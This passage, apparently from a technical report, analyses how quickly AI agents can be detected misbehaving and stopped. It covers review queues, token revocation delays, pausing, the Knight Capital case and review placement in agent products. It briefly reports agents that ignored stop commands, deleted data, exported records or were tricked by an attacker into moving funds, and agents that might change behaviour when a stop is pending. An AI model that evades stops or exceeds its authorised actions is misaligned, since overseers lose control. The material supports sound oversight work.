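How quickly someone opens an alarm and decides what to do depends partly on whether they were already following the agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never deliberately read an agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it or at the action logs only skimmed them. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as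 an unusually long run. Correcting an agent mid-run was also unreliable. One developer found that an agent still did not get back on track after being given the right information, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers saw little need to watch because they gave agents small tasks and checked the output afterwards. Checking afterwards makes sense for a task lasting a few minutes, but less so for a long one. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a study by Anthropic found that top users let its coding agent work for more than forty minutes at a time. The Decoder adds that new users let the agent run without approving any steps in about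 20% of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Digital Watch reports that experienced users also interrupt more, while The Decoder describes little difference. Someone who gets an alarm in the fortieth minute first has to work out what the agent has been doing, so deciding whether to intervene takes longer.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents also makes people worse at supervising them. They draw on the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators of more automated systems get less practice and are less prepared to step in. They also describe approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its own product in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The argument is plausible,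 but much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from users' own accounts. Neither this paper nor the interviews measured how long people take to respond to an agent's alarm.

In the worst case, nobody responds. Wang and colleagues cite a driver whose Tesla hit a tractor-trailer. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. During that time, the driver's hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

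### Takeover times in automated driving

Driving researchers have often measured how quickly a driver supervising an automated car can take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines takeover time as the interval from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. This includes the time the driver takes to notice the request, decide what to do and send the command, but not the time the car takes to respond.

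Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The average takeover took 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same study show what makes people faster or slower:

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
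|---|---|
| More time available rather than less | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device rather than not | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Second takeover rather than first | 1.00 second faster |
| Able to anticipate the request rather than not | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Request by sound or vibration rather than by sight alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The last two rows rest on five or fewer studies each.

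Individual drivers vary even more than these averages suggest. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that 26 people in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over at 70 mph when nothing was urgent. The researchers, Eriksson and Stanton, advised designers to allow for the full range instead of the average. They also warned that a short deadline can make drivers swerve or brake harshly.

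Takeover times on real roads may differ from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. This is less than half the average in Zhang's collection, but the drivers and situations were different too.

These times are too short to use for agents, because a driver is already at the controls, while an agent's supervisor may be asleep or in a meeting. But the effects of practice and expectation probably carry over, so a drill will underestimate I if staff expect it or have just done one. An audible alert is also likely to work better than a coloured light on a dashboard.

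Liang and colleagues found that takeovers improve when drivers have somewhat more time than they need, but get worse when they have far more. One study they cite suggests that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm.

### When alarms queue for a reviewer

If many agents share one reviewer, an alarm may have to wait its turn. Suppose the reviewer needs five minutes per alarm on average, and so can clear 12 an hour. The simplest queueing model, which also described the monitor's own backlog, gives

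average time per alarm, in hours = 1 / (12 − alarms arriving per hour)

This includes the five minutes of review.

| Alarms per hour | Average time to clear an alarm | One alarm in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 11 | 60 minutes | 3 hours |

Going from 10 alarms an hour to 11 doubles the average. At 12 or more, the backlog keeps growing.

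The model assumes that alarms arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that one reviewer works without breaks, takes alarms in order of arrival and has been working long enough for the average wait to level off. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average time from alarm to completed review at 11 alarms an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of 60. But a single fault can set off many alarms at once, which makes the wait longer than the model predicts.

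At 11 alarms an hour, a second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the average time from 60 minutes to just over six. The team could also review urgent alarms first. If one of the 11 is urgent, it takes 10 minutes on average and the others take 65. This works only if the team can tell which alarms are urgent before anyone reviews them.

Reducing false alarms may be easier still. If nearly all the alarms are false, halving them brings the average down to about nine minutes. According to the formula for the wait for evidence, raising the threshold enough to halve the false alarms delays a real alarm by ln 2 / K steps, where K is the information gained per step. With 0.5 nats per step and ten seconds between steps, that is about 14 seconds, which can be much less than the time saved by having fewer false alarms.

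### Reaching everything the agent started

A stop command typed into the chat may have to wait like any other message, which is probably why OpenClaw kept clearing its owner's inbox after being told to stop. Even after the command reaches the model, the agent may not stop. Wang and colleagues found that users who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, for example through a second device or an administrator. One man's Alexa speaker was playing loud music at 2 a.m., and he could not stop it from his phone. It stopped only when police entered the apartment and unplugged it.

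A reliable stop needs its own route to the program that executes the tool calls, so it works whatever the model does. The team should test it during a long tool call, because a stop that waits for the current call to finish will be slowest then.

Ending the main program may leave other parts running. On Linux, for example, ending a process does not by itself end the processes it started. A separate scheduler starts a scheduled job at the set time whether or not the agent still exists. Work sent to another machine can also continue after the first machine shuts down.

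The team can make an agent and its subagents easier to stop by running them in one container, which an operator can shut down as a whole. Scheduled and remote jobs need a label identifying the run that created them, so that the stop program can find and cancel them. The stop program must also clear queued instructions. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an attacker tricked a trading agent into moving funds, and nobody saw the queued instructions until cryptocurrency worth about $106,200 had left the wallet.

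### Access that continues after revocation

Revoking the agent's access should stop even processes the team has overlooked, but it can take time to work. Programs usually prove their right to use a service with an access token, a temporary pass they send with each request. Many services accept a token until it expires without checking whether the account behind it is still active. By default, tokens from Microsoft's identity service last one hour. If an administrator disables the account at a random moment in that hour, the token works for another 30 minutes on average, and for almost an hour at worst.

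Microsoft also offers continuous access evaluation, in which the identity service notifies other services when an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions. This is meant to cut off access almost immediately, but the notification can take up to 15 minutes. Tokens can last up to 28 hours because expiry matters less, so a service that misses a notification could keep accepting requests for much longer than it would without continuous access evaluation.

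Agents often run under a service identity, an account for a program instead of a person, and continuous access evaluation covers these accounts more narrowly. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to data such as mail and files. The application's developer has to opt in, and it doesn't cover managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft manages.

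One independent test found a longer delay than the documentation suggests. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* reports that a deleted service identity could still send requests to Microsoft Graph up to 24 hours after the token was issued. The author suspected that licensing was the reason. The test is undated, and Microsoft may have changed the behaviour since. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses a post from August on "instant revocation" for these identities. A team can measure the delay in its own system by deleting a test identity during a drill and continuing to send requests.

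Changing an agent's permissions can be slower than disabling its account:

| Change | Documented time to take effect |
|---|---|
| Microsoft: disabling an account, with continuous access evaluation | Nearly immediate, but up to 15 minutes |
| Microsoft: disabling an account, without it | Up to an hour, when the token expires |
| Microsoft: changing group membership or an access policy | Up to a day, or two hours for some policy changes |
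| Google Cloud: changing an access policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
| Google Cloud: changing group membership | Several minutes, potentially hours |

The Google figures come from Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, which adds that removing a member from a group generally takes longer than adding one. A team that times how quickly a new permission starts working will therefore underestimate how long a removal takes. *Delays in Google IAM permissions propagating*, from the research platform Terra, reports waits for new permissions of a couple of minutes and, in rare cases, a few hours.

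Taking an agent out of a group is therefore a poor emergency stop. For urgent cases, Microsoft recommends revoking the user's sessions directly. A team can also avoid much of the wait by having a gateway, a small program it controls, hold the credential instead of the agent and make each request for the agent. Closing the gateway blocks the next request at once, though it cannot recall requests the service has already accepted.

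### Pausing first and deciding later

People are often the slowest part of stopping an agent, so it helps to limit the harm before anyone has to make a decision. In a two-stage stop, the alarm automatically pauses the run. The gateway holds new tool calls and the scheduler suspends the run's jobs, while the agent's files and conversation history stay in place. A person then reads the record and decides whether to resume the run, correct it or end it. Similarly, a self-driving car can slow down by itself while the driver takes over.

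Suppose pausing an agent takes two seconds and the reviewer receives 11 alarms an hour. Without the pause, a misbehaving agent would keep working for an average of an hour before the reviewer cleared its alarm, whereas the pause prevents it from starting anything new after two seconds. If no effects are already under way and the harm does not grow while the agent is paused, the intervention delay, I, is two seconds.

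The queue still reduces output, because paused agents do no work. The average number of paused agents is the alarm arrival rate multiplied by the average time per alarm. At 11 alarms an hour, an average of 11 agents would be paused, compared with 5 at 10 alarms an hour and 1 at 6.

A mistaken pause only delays the run, so the monitor can pause an agent on weaker evidence than it would need to end the run. But if it pauses too often, approval fatigue returns, and reviewers resume runs they have barely looked at. The agent should also stay paused if nobody answers. If it resumes automatically after ten minutes, it will continue unreviewed whenever the reviewer is too busy to respond.

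The pause has to be easy to reverse, so disabling the agent's account is usually the wrong way to pause it. When an administrator re-enables a user account soon after disabling it, Microsoft's SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. Disabling the account fits better in the second stage, unless someone may have stolen the credential. The drill should also include resuming the run, because a token may have expired or a colleague may have changed a file during the pause.

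### When a pause does harm

Some tasks are dangerous to interrupt halfway. An agent might have withdrawn money from one account without yet depositing it in another, or locked a shop's order database to reorganise it. If it has changed a server's password but not yet updated the programs that use the password, those programs will stop working. Pausing the agent at such a point causes harm, which may grow until a reviewer responds to the alarm. The pause therefore has its own H, and the reviewer has to decide before it runs out.

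One remedy is to mark safe points in the task, where the agent can stop without leaving anything half-finished. When an alarm comes, the agent can continue to the next safe point or undo its work back to the previous one. The time this takes counts towards I. If reorganising the database takes 90 seconds and the agent has to finish it, I can be as long as 90 seconds, however fast the pause button is. But if the alarm concerns the step itself, such as deleting a database, the agent should stop immediately, because finishing the step would complete the harm.

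Safe points don't help with continuous jobs, such as controlling a cooling system or blocking a cyberattack. These jobs need a fallback that takes over while the agent is paused, such as a fixed setting or a simpler controller.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to interrupt them and bring them to a halt in a safe state, but it sets no general limit on how long this may take. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and many agents may not count as high-risk.

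A team can find when it is unsafe to pause its agent by pausing a test run after each step and checking the state of the affected systems. If a pause leaves orders blocked or money missing, the team needs to add a safe point or a fallback before it lets the monitor pause the agent automatically.

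## Deciding which delay to reduce first

Once a team has measured its monitoring delay (D) and its intervention delay (I), it can calculate how much cutting either would help. Suppose D averages 40 seconds, I averages 15 seconds, and the irreversibility horizon (H) is 60 seconds. The averages total 55 seconds, which leaves five seconds to spare, but both delays vary. For simplicity, assume the delays are independent and exponentially distributed.

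The stop comes too late if D alone is longer than H, or if the alarm comes in time but I is longer than the time that remains. Adding up the chances of these cases gives

P(D + I > H) = (d · exp(−H/d) − i · exp(−H/i)) / (d − i)

where d and i are the averages of D and I, and the two averages differ. With d = 40 and i = 15, the stop is late 34.6% of the time.

| Change | Late stops if H = 60 s | Late stops if H = 180 s |
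|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 1.8% |
| Halve D, from 40 to 20 s | 14.4% | 0.05% |
| Halve I, from 15 to 7.5 s | 27.5% | 1.4% |
| Cut D by 7.5 s, to 32.5 s | 27.7% | 0.7% |
| Remove D entirely | 1.8% | Under 0.001% |
| Remove I entirely | 22.3% | 1.1% |

With a 60-second horizon, cutting 7.5 seconds from either average delay helps about the same amount. Halving D helps far more than halving I only because D averages 40 seconds and I averages 15, so halving D saves 20 seconds and halving I saves 7.5. If a supplier promises to make a part "twice as fast", the team can't tell how much that would help until it knows how long the part takes now.

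With a 180-second horizon, cutting the average of D or I by the same amount no longer prevents the same number of late stops. Late stops are now rare, and most happen because D is unusually long. Cutting the average of an exponential delay shortens its longest values most, so taking 7.5 seconds off the average of D prevents more than half of the late stops, while taking 7.5 seconds off the average of I prevents less than a quarter. A change that saves the same amount of time every time, such as removing a fixed wait before the log is readable, has the same effect whichever delay it shortens. A team that can tolerate very few late stops should therefore compare the longest measured delays as well as the averages.

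The calculation also assumes that the monitor raises an alarm for every failure and that the stop always works. If the monitor misses one failure in ten, the share of failures not stopped in time rises from 34.6% to 41.1%, and shortening the delays cannot bring it below 10%. The result is the same if the monitor catches every failure but one stop in ten fails.

### Why a second saved is not always worth the same

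The formal equivalence of D and I assumes that a team can change one delay without changing anything else. In practice, a more sensitive monitor shortens D but sends reviewers more alarms, which lengthens I. For a reviewer who can clear 12 alarms an hour, an increase from 10 alarms an hour to 11 adds 30 minutes to the average time an alarm takes to clear, including its wait in the queue. If nearly all the alarms are false and each step takes ten seconds and provides 0.5 nats of evidence, lowering the alarm threshold enough to cause that increase brings a real alarm forward by only about two seconds.

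*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the review queue as part of the monitor's setting. A monitor that flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. At five minutes each, one reviewer would need more than 800 hours to check them.

Small differences between agents can also have a large effect on the queue. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. If a reviewer received either system's share of 30 tasks an hour, the average time to clear a task would be about four hours for the first system and 19 minutes for the second.

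Overloaded reviewers may also make worse decisions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this with 125 agent actions, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or a block. A guard program gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

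| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing every action was always worse than reviewing about two thirds of them. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The actions were also deliberately hard for the guard to judge, so the percentages are no guide to ordinary work. A team would have to find out how much its own reviewers can handle before more review makes results worse.

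*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. Automated filters examine the flags first and narrow them down for human review. But where people review one flag in 2,000, raising flags earlier helps only if the filters pass on the right ones or if a flag can pause the agent automatically.

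A delay after the alarm has one advantage over a delay before it, because the team can use new evidence to cancel a stop before it takes effect. Suppose a monitor raises 20 alarms a day, two of them real, and one more minute of records would clear 12 of the 18 false ones. If each stop takes a minute to take effect, the team can cancel those 12 and interrupt only eight runs. If stops are instant but the records reach the monitor a minute late, the team interrupts all 20 runs, because the evidence that would clear the 12 has not yet arrived. The total delay is one minute in both cases, so the chance to cancel prevents some unnecessary interruptions but does not make justified stops any faster.

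A team can also be more certain of a reduction in I than of one in D. It can rehearse a stop repeatedly, and a stop that cuts off all of an agent's access works whatever went wrong. In real runs the onset of a fault is usually unknown, so estimates of D depend on planted faults. A monitor that detects those quickly may be slower with others, as the language-model judge in the StepShield benchmark was on the larger set of runs.

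The cost of saving a second also differs between the two delays, and it changes as the team makes improvements. Suppose that, with a 60-second horizon, a $5,000 gateway halves I and a $20,000 monitor cuts D from 40 to 30 seconds. The gateway lowers the share of late stops by 7.1 percentage points, or 1.4 points per $1,000. The monitor lowers it by 9.4 points, or 0.5 per $1,000, so the gateway is the better first purchase. After that, even removing the rest of I would lower the share by only 5.2 points, while the monitor would still lower it by 9.4.

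If an agent can tell that a stop is pending, it may change its behavior before the stop takes effect, which can make the time after the alarm riskier than the time before it.

### What 695 incidents reveal about the two delays

Incident records could in principle show which delay causes more harm. Wang and colleagues collected 242 high-autonomy incidents, in which the agent took the lead and people only delegated, approved or observed, and 453 in which people took part in each of the agent's contributions.

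| What went wrong | High autonomy, of 242 | Low autonomy, of 453 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 38 | 114 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no time to intervene | 54 | 6 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 17 | 25 |
| Nobody could effectively repair the harm | 20 | 22 |

Wang and colleagues counted incidents that became public, not how often each failure happens, so the 38 and the 17 do not show that late detection is about twice as serious a problem as failed intervention. They warn against this kind of reading and draw no conclusions from differences in size. One incident can also appear in several rows, so the rows cannot be added up. Failures that nobody noticed rarely become public, which probably makes the first row the least complete.

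The largest high-autonomy group, with no time to intervene, does not show which delay to reduce. "No time" means only that D + I was longer than H, which could be because D was long, I was long or H was short. The group includes the PocketOS deletion, where a faster monitor or stop could not have saved anything once the call had run. It also includes a financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records after a request worded like routine administration. The export needed no approval, and the log recorded it only after the data had left. Faster logging would have shortened D, but probably not enough, because nobody can recall exported data.

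Failed repairs also depend largely on H. In one case, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear a project's cache, and the agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Stopping the agent afterwards could not have restored the files.

With better records, analysts could separate these causes. Wang and colleagues point out that neither database they used shows how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether it had to pass a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. An incident report would also need to give the times of the onset, the alarm and the last harmful effect so that analysts could calculate D and I.

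### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Researchers can vary the moment of intervention in an experiment, but not in incident records. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulates an online shop's back office, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. The simulation can return to its exact state before any step of a recorded run. Another language model chooses one step and replaces the agent's action there, and the original agent then continues on its own.

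Canale and Soulis ran each continuation five times. They also replayed the agent's own action five times from the same point, because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without help. The score is the difference between the two success rates, in percentage points. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the correction and in one of five without it, the correction scores 60 points.

In one part of the experiment, the correcting model saw the whole run and knew that it had failed. In the other, it supervised live and did not know how the run would end. Before each irreversible action, such as issuing a refund or sending an e-mail, it saw the run so far and the action about to happen. It could replace one action per run. The live part used the same 62 failed runs, mixed with 25 successful ones.

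OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points after the fact when it could choose the step at which to intervene. When Canale and Soulis made it intervene at the last step of every run, it scored 28.1, a loss of 17.1 points (95% interval 6 to 28). A plausible reason is that by the last step the agent has often issued a wrong refund or skipped several necessary ones, and a single action cannot correct this.

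Some late interventions did succeed, though. When models chose the last step themselves, 90% of the continuations succeeded, because those runs typically needed only one more action. Interventions between the middle and the three-quarter point of a run did worst. The 17.1 points therefore measure the loss from a badly placed intervention for one model, and they cannot be converted into seconds of D or I because the simulation pauses until the supervisor responds.

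Four models took part in both roles, which allows a comparison on the 62 failed runs:

| Model | Score after the fact | Score as live supervisor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

Only the difference for GPT-6.1 Sol is statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that explaining and preventing are generally separate skills. This model fell short even though it was good at identifying which runs needed help. It intervened in all 62 failed runs and in only three of the 25 successful ones. It also intervened earlier than the other supervisors. In 81% of its interventions on failed runs, it made the agent read a document or record instead of correcting the pending action, so the agent could still make its mistake later.

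All five live supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failed runs, yet the best one raised the success rate by only 45.5 points. The main limit was their choice of when and how to intervene. A team that measures only how early its monitor raises an alarm would miss this problem.

A faster supervisor may also intervene less well. The two best supervisors, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the small open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, averaged 5,906 and 8,660 tokens per check, while GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1,008. At 100 tokens a second, those checks would take about 59, 87 and 10 seconds. Five models are too few to show that the longer reasoning caused the better results, but a team that switches to a faster supervisor should check that its interventions remain as good.

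These results come from a single simulated workplace, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis estimate that each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Detection was not the main obstacle here, but it may be in settings where trouble is harder to recognise, such as the customer-service runs that Zhao and colleagues tested.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

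Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing program lost the firm more than $460 million in one morning. The program followed fixed rules for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to exchanges. It was not an AI agent, but the case is unusually well documented in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the commission's findings.

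In the preceding days, a technician had missed one of the program's eight servers when installing new code, and nobody checked the installation. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, and the new code reused the signal that had once activated it. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed purchases and sales without retesting Power Peg. As a result, the function no longer detected when an order was complete and kept sending more orders.

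Knight's first warnings of the fault came well before it lost any money. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the routing program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending unwanted orders. Senior staff noticed almost at once that large positions were building in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

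Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused incoming orders to activate the old function on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks.

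The split between D and I depends on the choice of onset. If the onset is the first error e-mail, the fault went unrecognised for about 89 minutes. If the onset is the first unwanted order, D was short, because senior staff saw the positions at the open, and most of the 45 minutes counts as I. The SEC order does not give the exact minute when senior staff realised something was wrong.

Acting on the e-mails could have prevented the entire loss. Once trading began, the losses averaged about $10 million a minute. If they had grown at a steady rate, disconnecting the program after five minutes would have limited them to roughly $50 million. The SEC found that a second check of the installation, or including the e-mails in routine monitoring, could have prevented the incident. It also found that Knight needed trading limits that blocked orders automatically, and clear guidance on when to disconnect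 a faulty system.

### Detection first or authority first

Knight's e-mails are a good argument for improving detection first. Ninety minutes before the market opened, staff could have fixed the server without hurry, and a mistaken repair would have done little harm. An early alarm leaves time for more interventions, including slow ones such as asking an expert. Even a perfect way to stop the system is no help if nobody knows it is failing. Undetected failures are also the most likely to be missing from the public record, so known incidents may make detection look less important than it is.

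Detection often has more room for improvement as well. In the example at the start, removing I leaves 22% of stops too late, while removing D leaves less than 2%. Many real teams probably have a similar imbalance where an automatic stop is in place but nobody watches the agent.

The rest of that morning supports reducing intervention delay first, by giving someone the authority and the means to intervene. Knight's senior staff saw the problem at the market open, and seeing the same screen earlier would not have helped them work out when or how to disconnect the program. OpenClaw's owner knew what was wrong within a minute or so but had no command that worked from a phone.

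A general stop also covers failures that nobody has thought of. In October 2011, a different Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded with safeguards against that particular mistake, including a checklist item for test data, but did not consider whether it could block erroneous orders from any system. An automatic limit on the whole firm's orders might have contained both incidents. One of Knight's trading groups already had a control that automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses exceeded a limit.

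A team that can pause an agent without ending its run can also detect problems earlier, because it can accept more false alarms and so lower the alarm threshold. Reducing I first can therefore shorten D later, whereas a more sensitive monitor tends to lengthen I.

Putting intervention first carries a risk, because a fast response can do harm, as Knight's attempt to fix the cause under pressure did. Disconnecting the program would have required no diagnosis, although it would have interrupted customers' orders. Whoever has authority to intervene should therefore start with the simplest action that limits the harm and leave repairs until afterwards.

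On balance, a team whose stop has never passed a realistic drill should get it to pass one first, which need not be expensive. Until then, the team does not know whether an alarm can prevent any harm. Once the stop works reliably, the remaining money should go to reducing whichever delay lets each dollar prevent more late stops, which will often be D.

### A delay-injection test

A team can find out which delay matters more by lengthening each one in a copy of its system. Lengthening a delay is much easier than shortening it, and it shows how sensitive the outcome is to that delay before the team works on reducing it.

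The team first plants faults with a known onset and decides which event counts as the loss. It mixes them with ordinary tasks, so that reviewers face a normal number of alarms. It then assigns each run at random to one of these versions, without telling the reviewers which:

| Version | Change to the system | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Find the current share of late stops |
| Late records | Hold each record for 15 seconds before the monitor can read it | Lengthen D |
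| Late response | Hold each stop command for 15 seconds, but let reviewers cancel it | Lengthen I |
| Ideal monitor | Raise an alarm at the planted onset, alongside the usual false alarms | Estimate the most a better monitor could gain |
| Instant stop | Let every alarm cut off the agent's access at once | Estimate the most a faster stop could gain |

For each run, the team records the times of the onset, the alarm, the last harmful effect and the loss, if there was one. It also counts how many sound runs were interrupted, because a system that stopped every run instantly would still score well on speed.

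If only the total delay matters, the team can predict the effect of the extra 15 seconds by adding 15 seconds to each baseline total and counting how many now exceed H. In the example at the start, the share of late stops would rise from 34.6% to 49.0%, whichever delay the team lengthened. If both versions match the prediction, the team can reduce whichever delay is easier to shorten.

If late records cause more damage than predicted, reviewers are probably acting on an outdated picture of the system, which is a reason to shorten D first. If a late response causes more damage than predicted, something is happening between the command and its effect. For example, the agent may be starting new jobs that then have to be found and stopped. If a late response leads to fewer interruptions of sound runs, reviewers are using the extra time to cancel mistaken stops, and the team should preserve their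 ability to do so when it shortens I.

Small differences take many runs to detect. A team needs about 390 runs of each version to distinguish a late-stop share of 49% from one of 59% with 80% power at the 5% significance level. It needs about 90 runs of each for a 20-point difference. Automated monitors and stops can handle that many runs, but reviewers cannot, so the team should first test the automated parts without reviewers, then use reviewers only for the comparisons that remain close. Testing every version on the same faults also reduces the number of runs needed.

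The team needs to run another version with a lower alarm threshold, for long enough that a queue can build up, because holding records back does not show how a more sensitive monitor would affect the reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the age of the queue, the number of approvals per hour and the share of decisions that reviewers override. It also recommends inserting known failures into the requests awaiting approval to see whether reviewers catch them. If the lower threshold triggers alarms ten seconds earlier but adds ten minutes to the wait for review, the team should add reviewers or automate the first pause before making the monitor more sensitive.

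## Choosing which actions wait for review

Actions that nobody can undo have to wait until a person or a program has checked them, because a faster alarm or stop does not help once the action has run. Waiting slows the agent, so the team has to choose which actions are worth the delay.

### Four times to review an action

The table starts with the choice that delays the agent most. D is the monitoring delay, and I is the intervention delay. H is the irreversibility horizon, measured here from when the action executes.

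| Review | Agent's wait | D | I | When H permits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The whole review | The review, before the action runs | Near zero | Always, even if H is zero |
| Timed hold | At most the length of the hold | The review | Near zero if the verdict comes during the hold | Always, if silence means refusal; otherwise when D + I is shorter than the hold plus H |
| In parallel | None, unless the reviewer objects | The review, while the action takes effect | Halting the agent and reversing the action | When D + I is shorter than H |
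| After the run | None | The rest of the run, the wait for a reviewer and the review | Reversing the action and whatever depends on it | When H is longer than all of this, often days |

Blocking review works even for irreversible actions, because a refused call never runs. The reviewer's time counts towards D, but the hold delays the point of no return by the same amount.

A timed hold limits the wait. Some e-mail programs, for example, hold each message for 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel it. If the message goes out unless a reviewer objects, an objection after 40 seconds is too late to prevent the harm. If an action is refused unless a reviewer approves it in time, a slow reviewer can't let harm through but may block a sound action. Refusal is the safer default where H is near zero, and execution is acceptable where the team could still reverse the action.

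With parallel review, the usual deadline applies. If the check takes two seconds, and halting the agent and reversing the action takes another ten, H must be longer than 12 seconds. This rules out parallel review for data exports but allows it for most edits to files under version control.

When review happens after the run, D is much longer than the time the review takes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake ten minutes into a three-hour run, and someone reads the record 12 hours after the run ends. D is then almost 15 hours. That delay is fine for a draft report, but not for a payment that settles overnight.

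### What waiting costs

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions and an automatic check of each one takes two seconds. If every action waits for its check, the checks add 400 seconds. If only the 10 actions (5%) with short horizons wait, the checks add 20 seconds. The team can still check the other 190 in parallel, and gives up only the guarantee that each of those checks finishes before its action runs. If a person reviewed the actions instead, at five minutes each, the delay would be almost 17 hours for all 200 or 50 minutes for the 10.

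False alarms can delay a run more than the checks do. Anthropic found that the automatic reviewer in its coding agent, Claude Code, wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions among its employees' tool calls. At that rate, a run with 200 checked actions has 0.8 false alarms on average, and 55% of such runs have at least one. If each false alarm halts unattended work until somebody responds an hour later, the average run loses 48 minutes, about seven times as long as the checks take. Checking only ten actions reduces the loss to 2.4 minutes. The real saving would probably be smaller, because actions with short horizons tend to look riskier and so trigger more false alarms.

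Claude Code avoids most of this delay by returning the refusal to the agent with a reason instead of halting. The agent usually finds another way to proceed. If a retry takes 30 seconds, the 0.8 false alarms add 24 seconds instead of 48 minutes. Continuing after a refusal is easier with blocking review than with parallel review, because a call refused before it runs has changed nothing, while a parallel check may leave a half-finished action that someone has to repair before the agent can continue.

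### What current products hold for review

Claude Code's automatic review, called auto mode, is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the program first applies the user's rules. It then lets the agent read files and edit files in its working folder, with a few exceptions. Most other actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, wait for review by a second model, the classifier.

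If the classifier returns no result, the action does not run. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. If no user is available, the refused action stays blocked and the agent keeps working. An earlier version ended the run at that point.

The classifier works in two stages to save time. The first stage gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons about the calls the first has flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of harmful actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30%.

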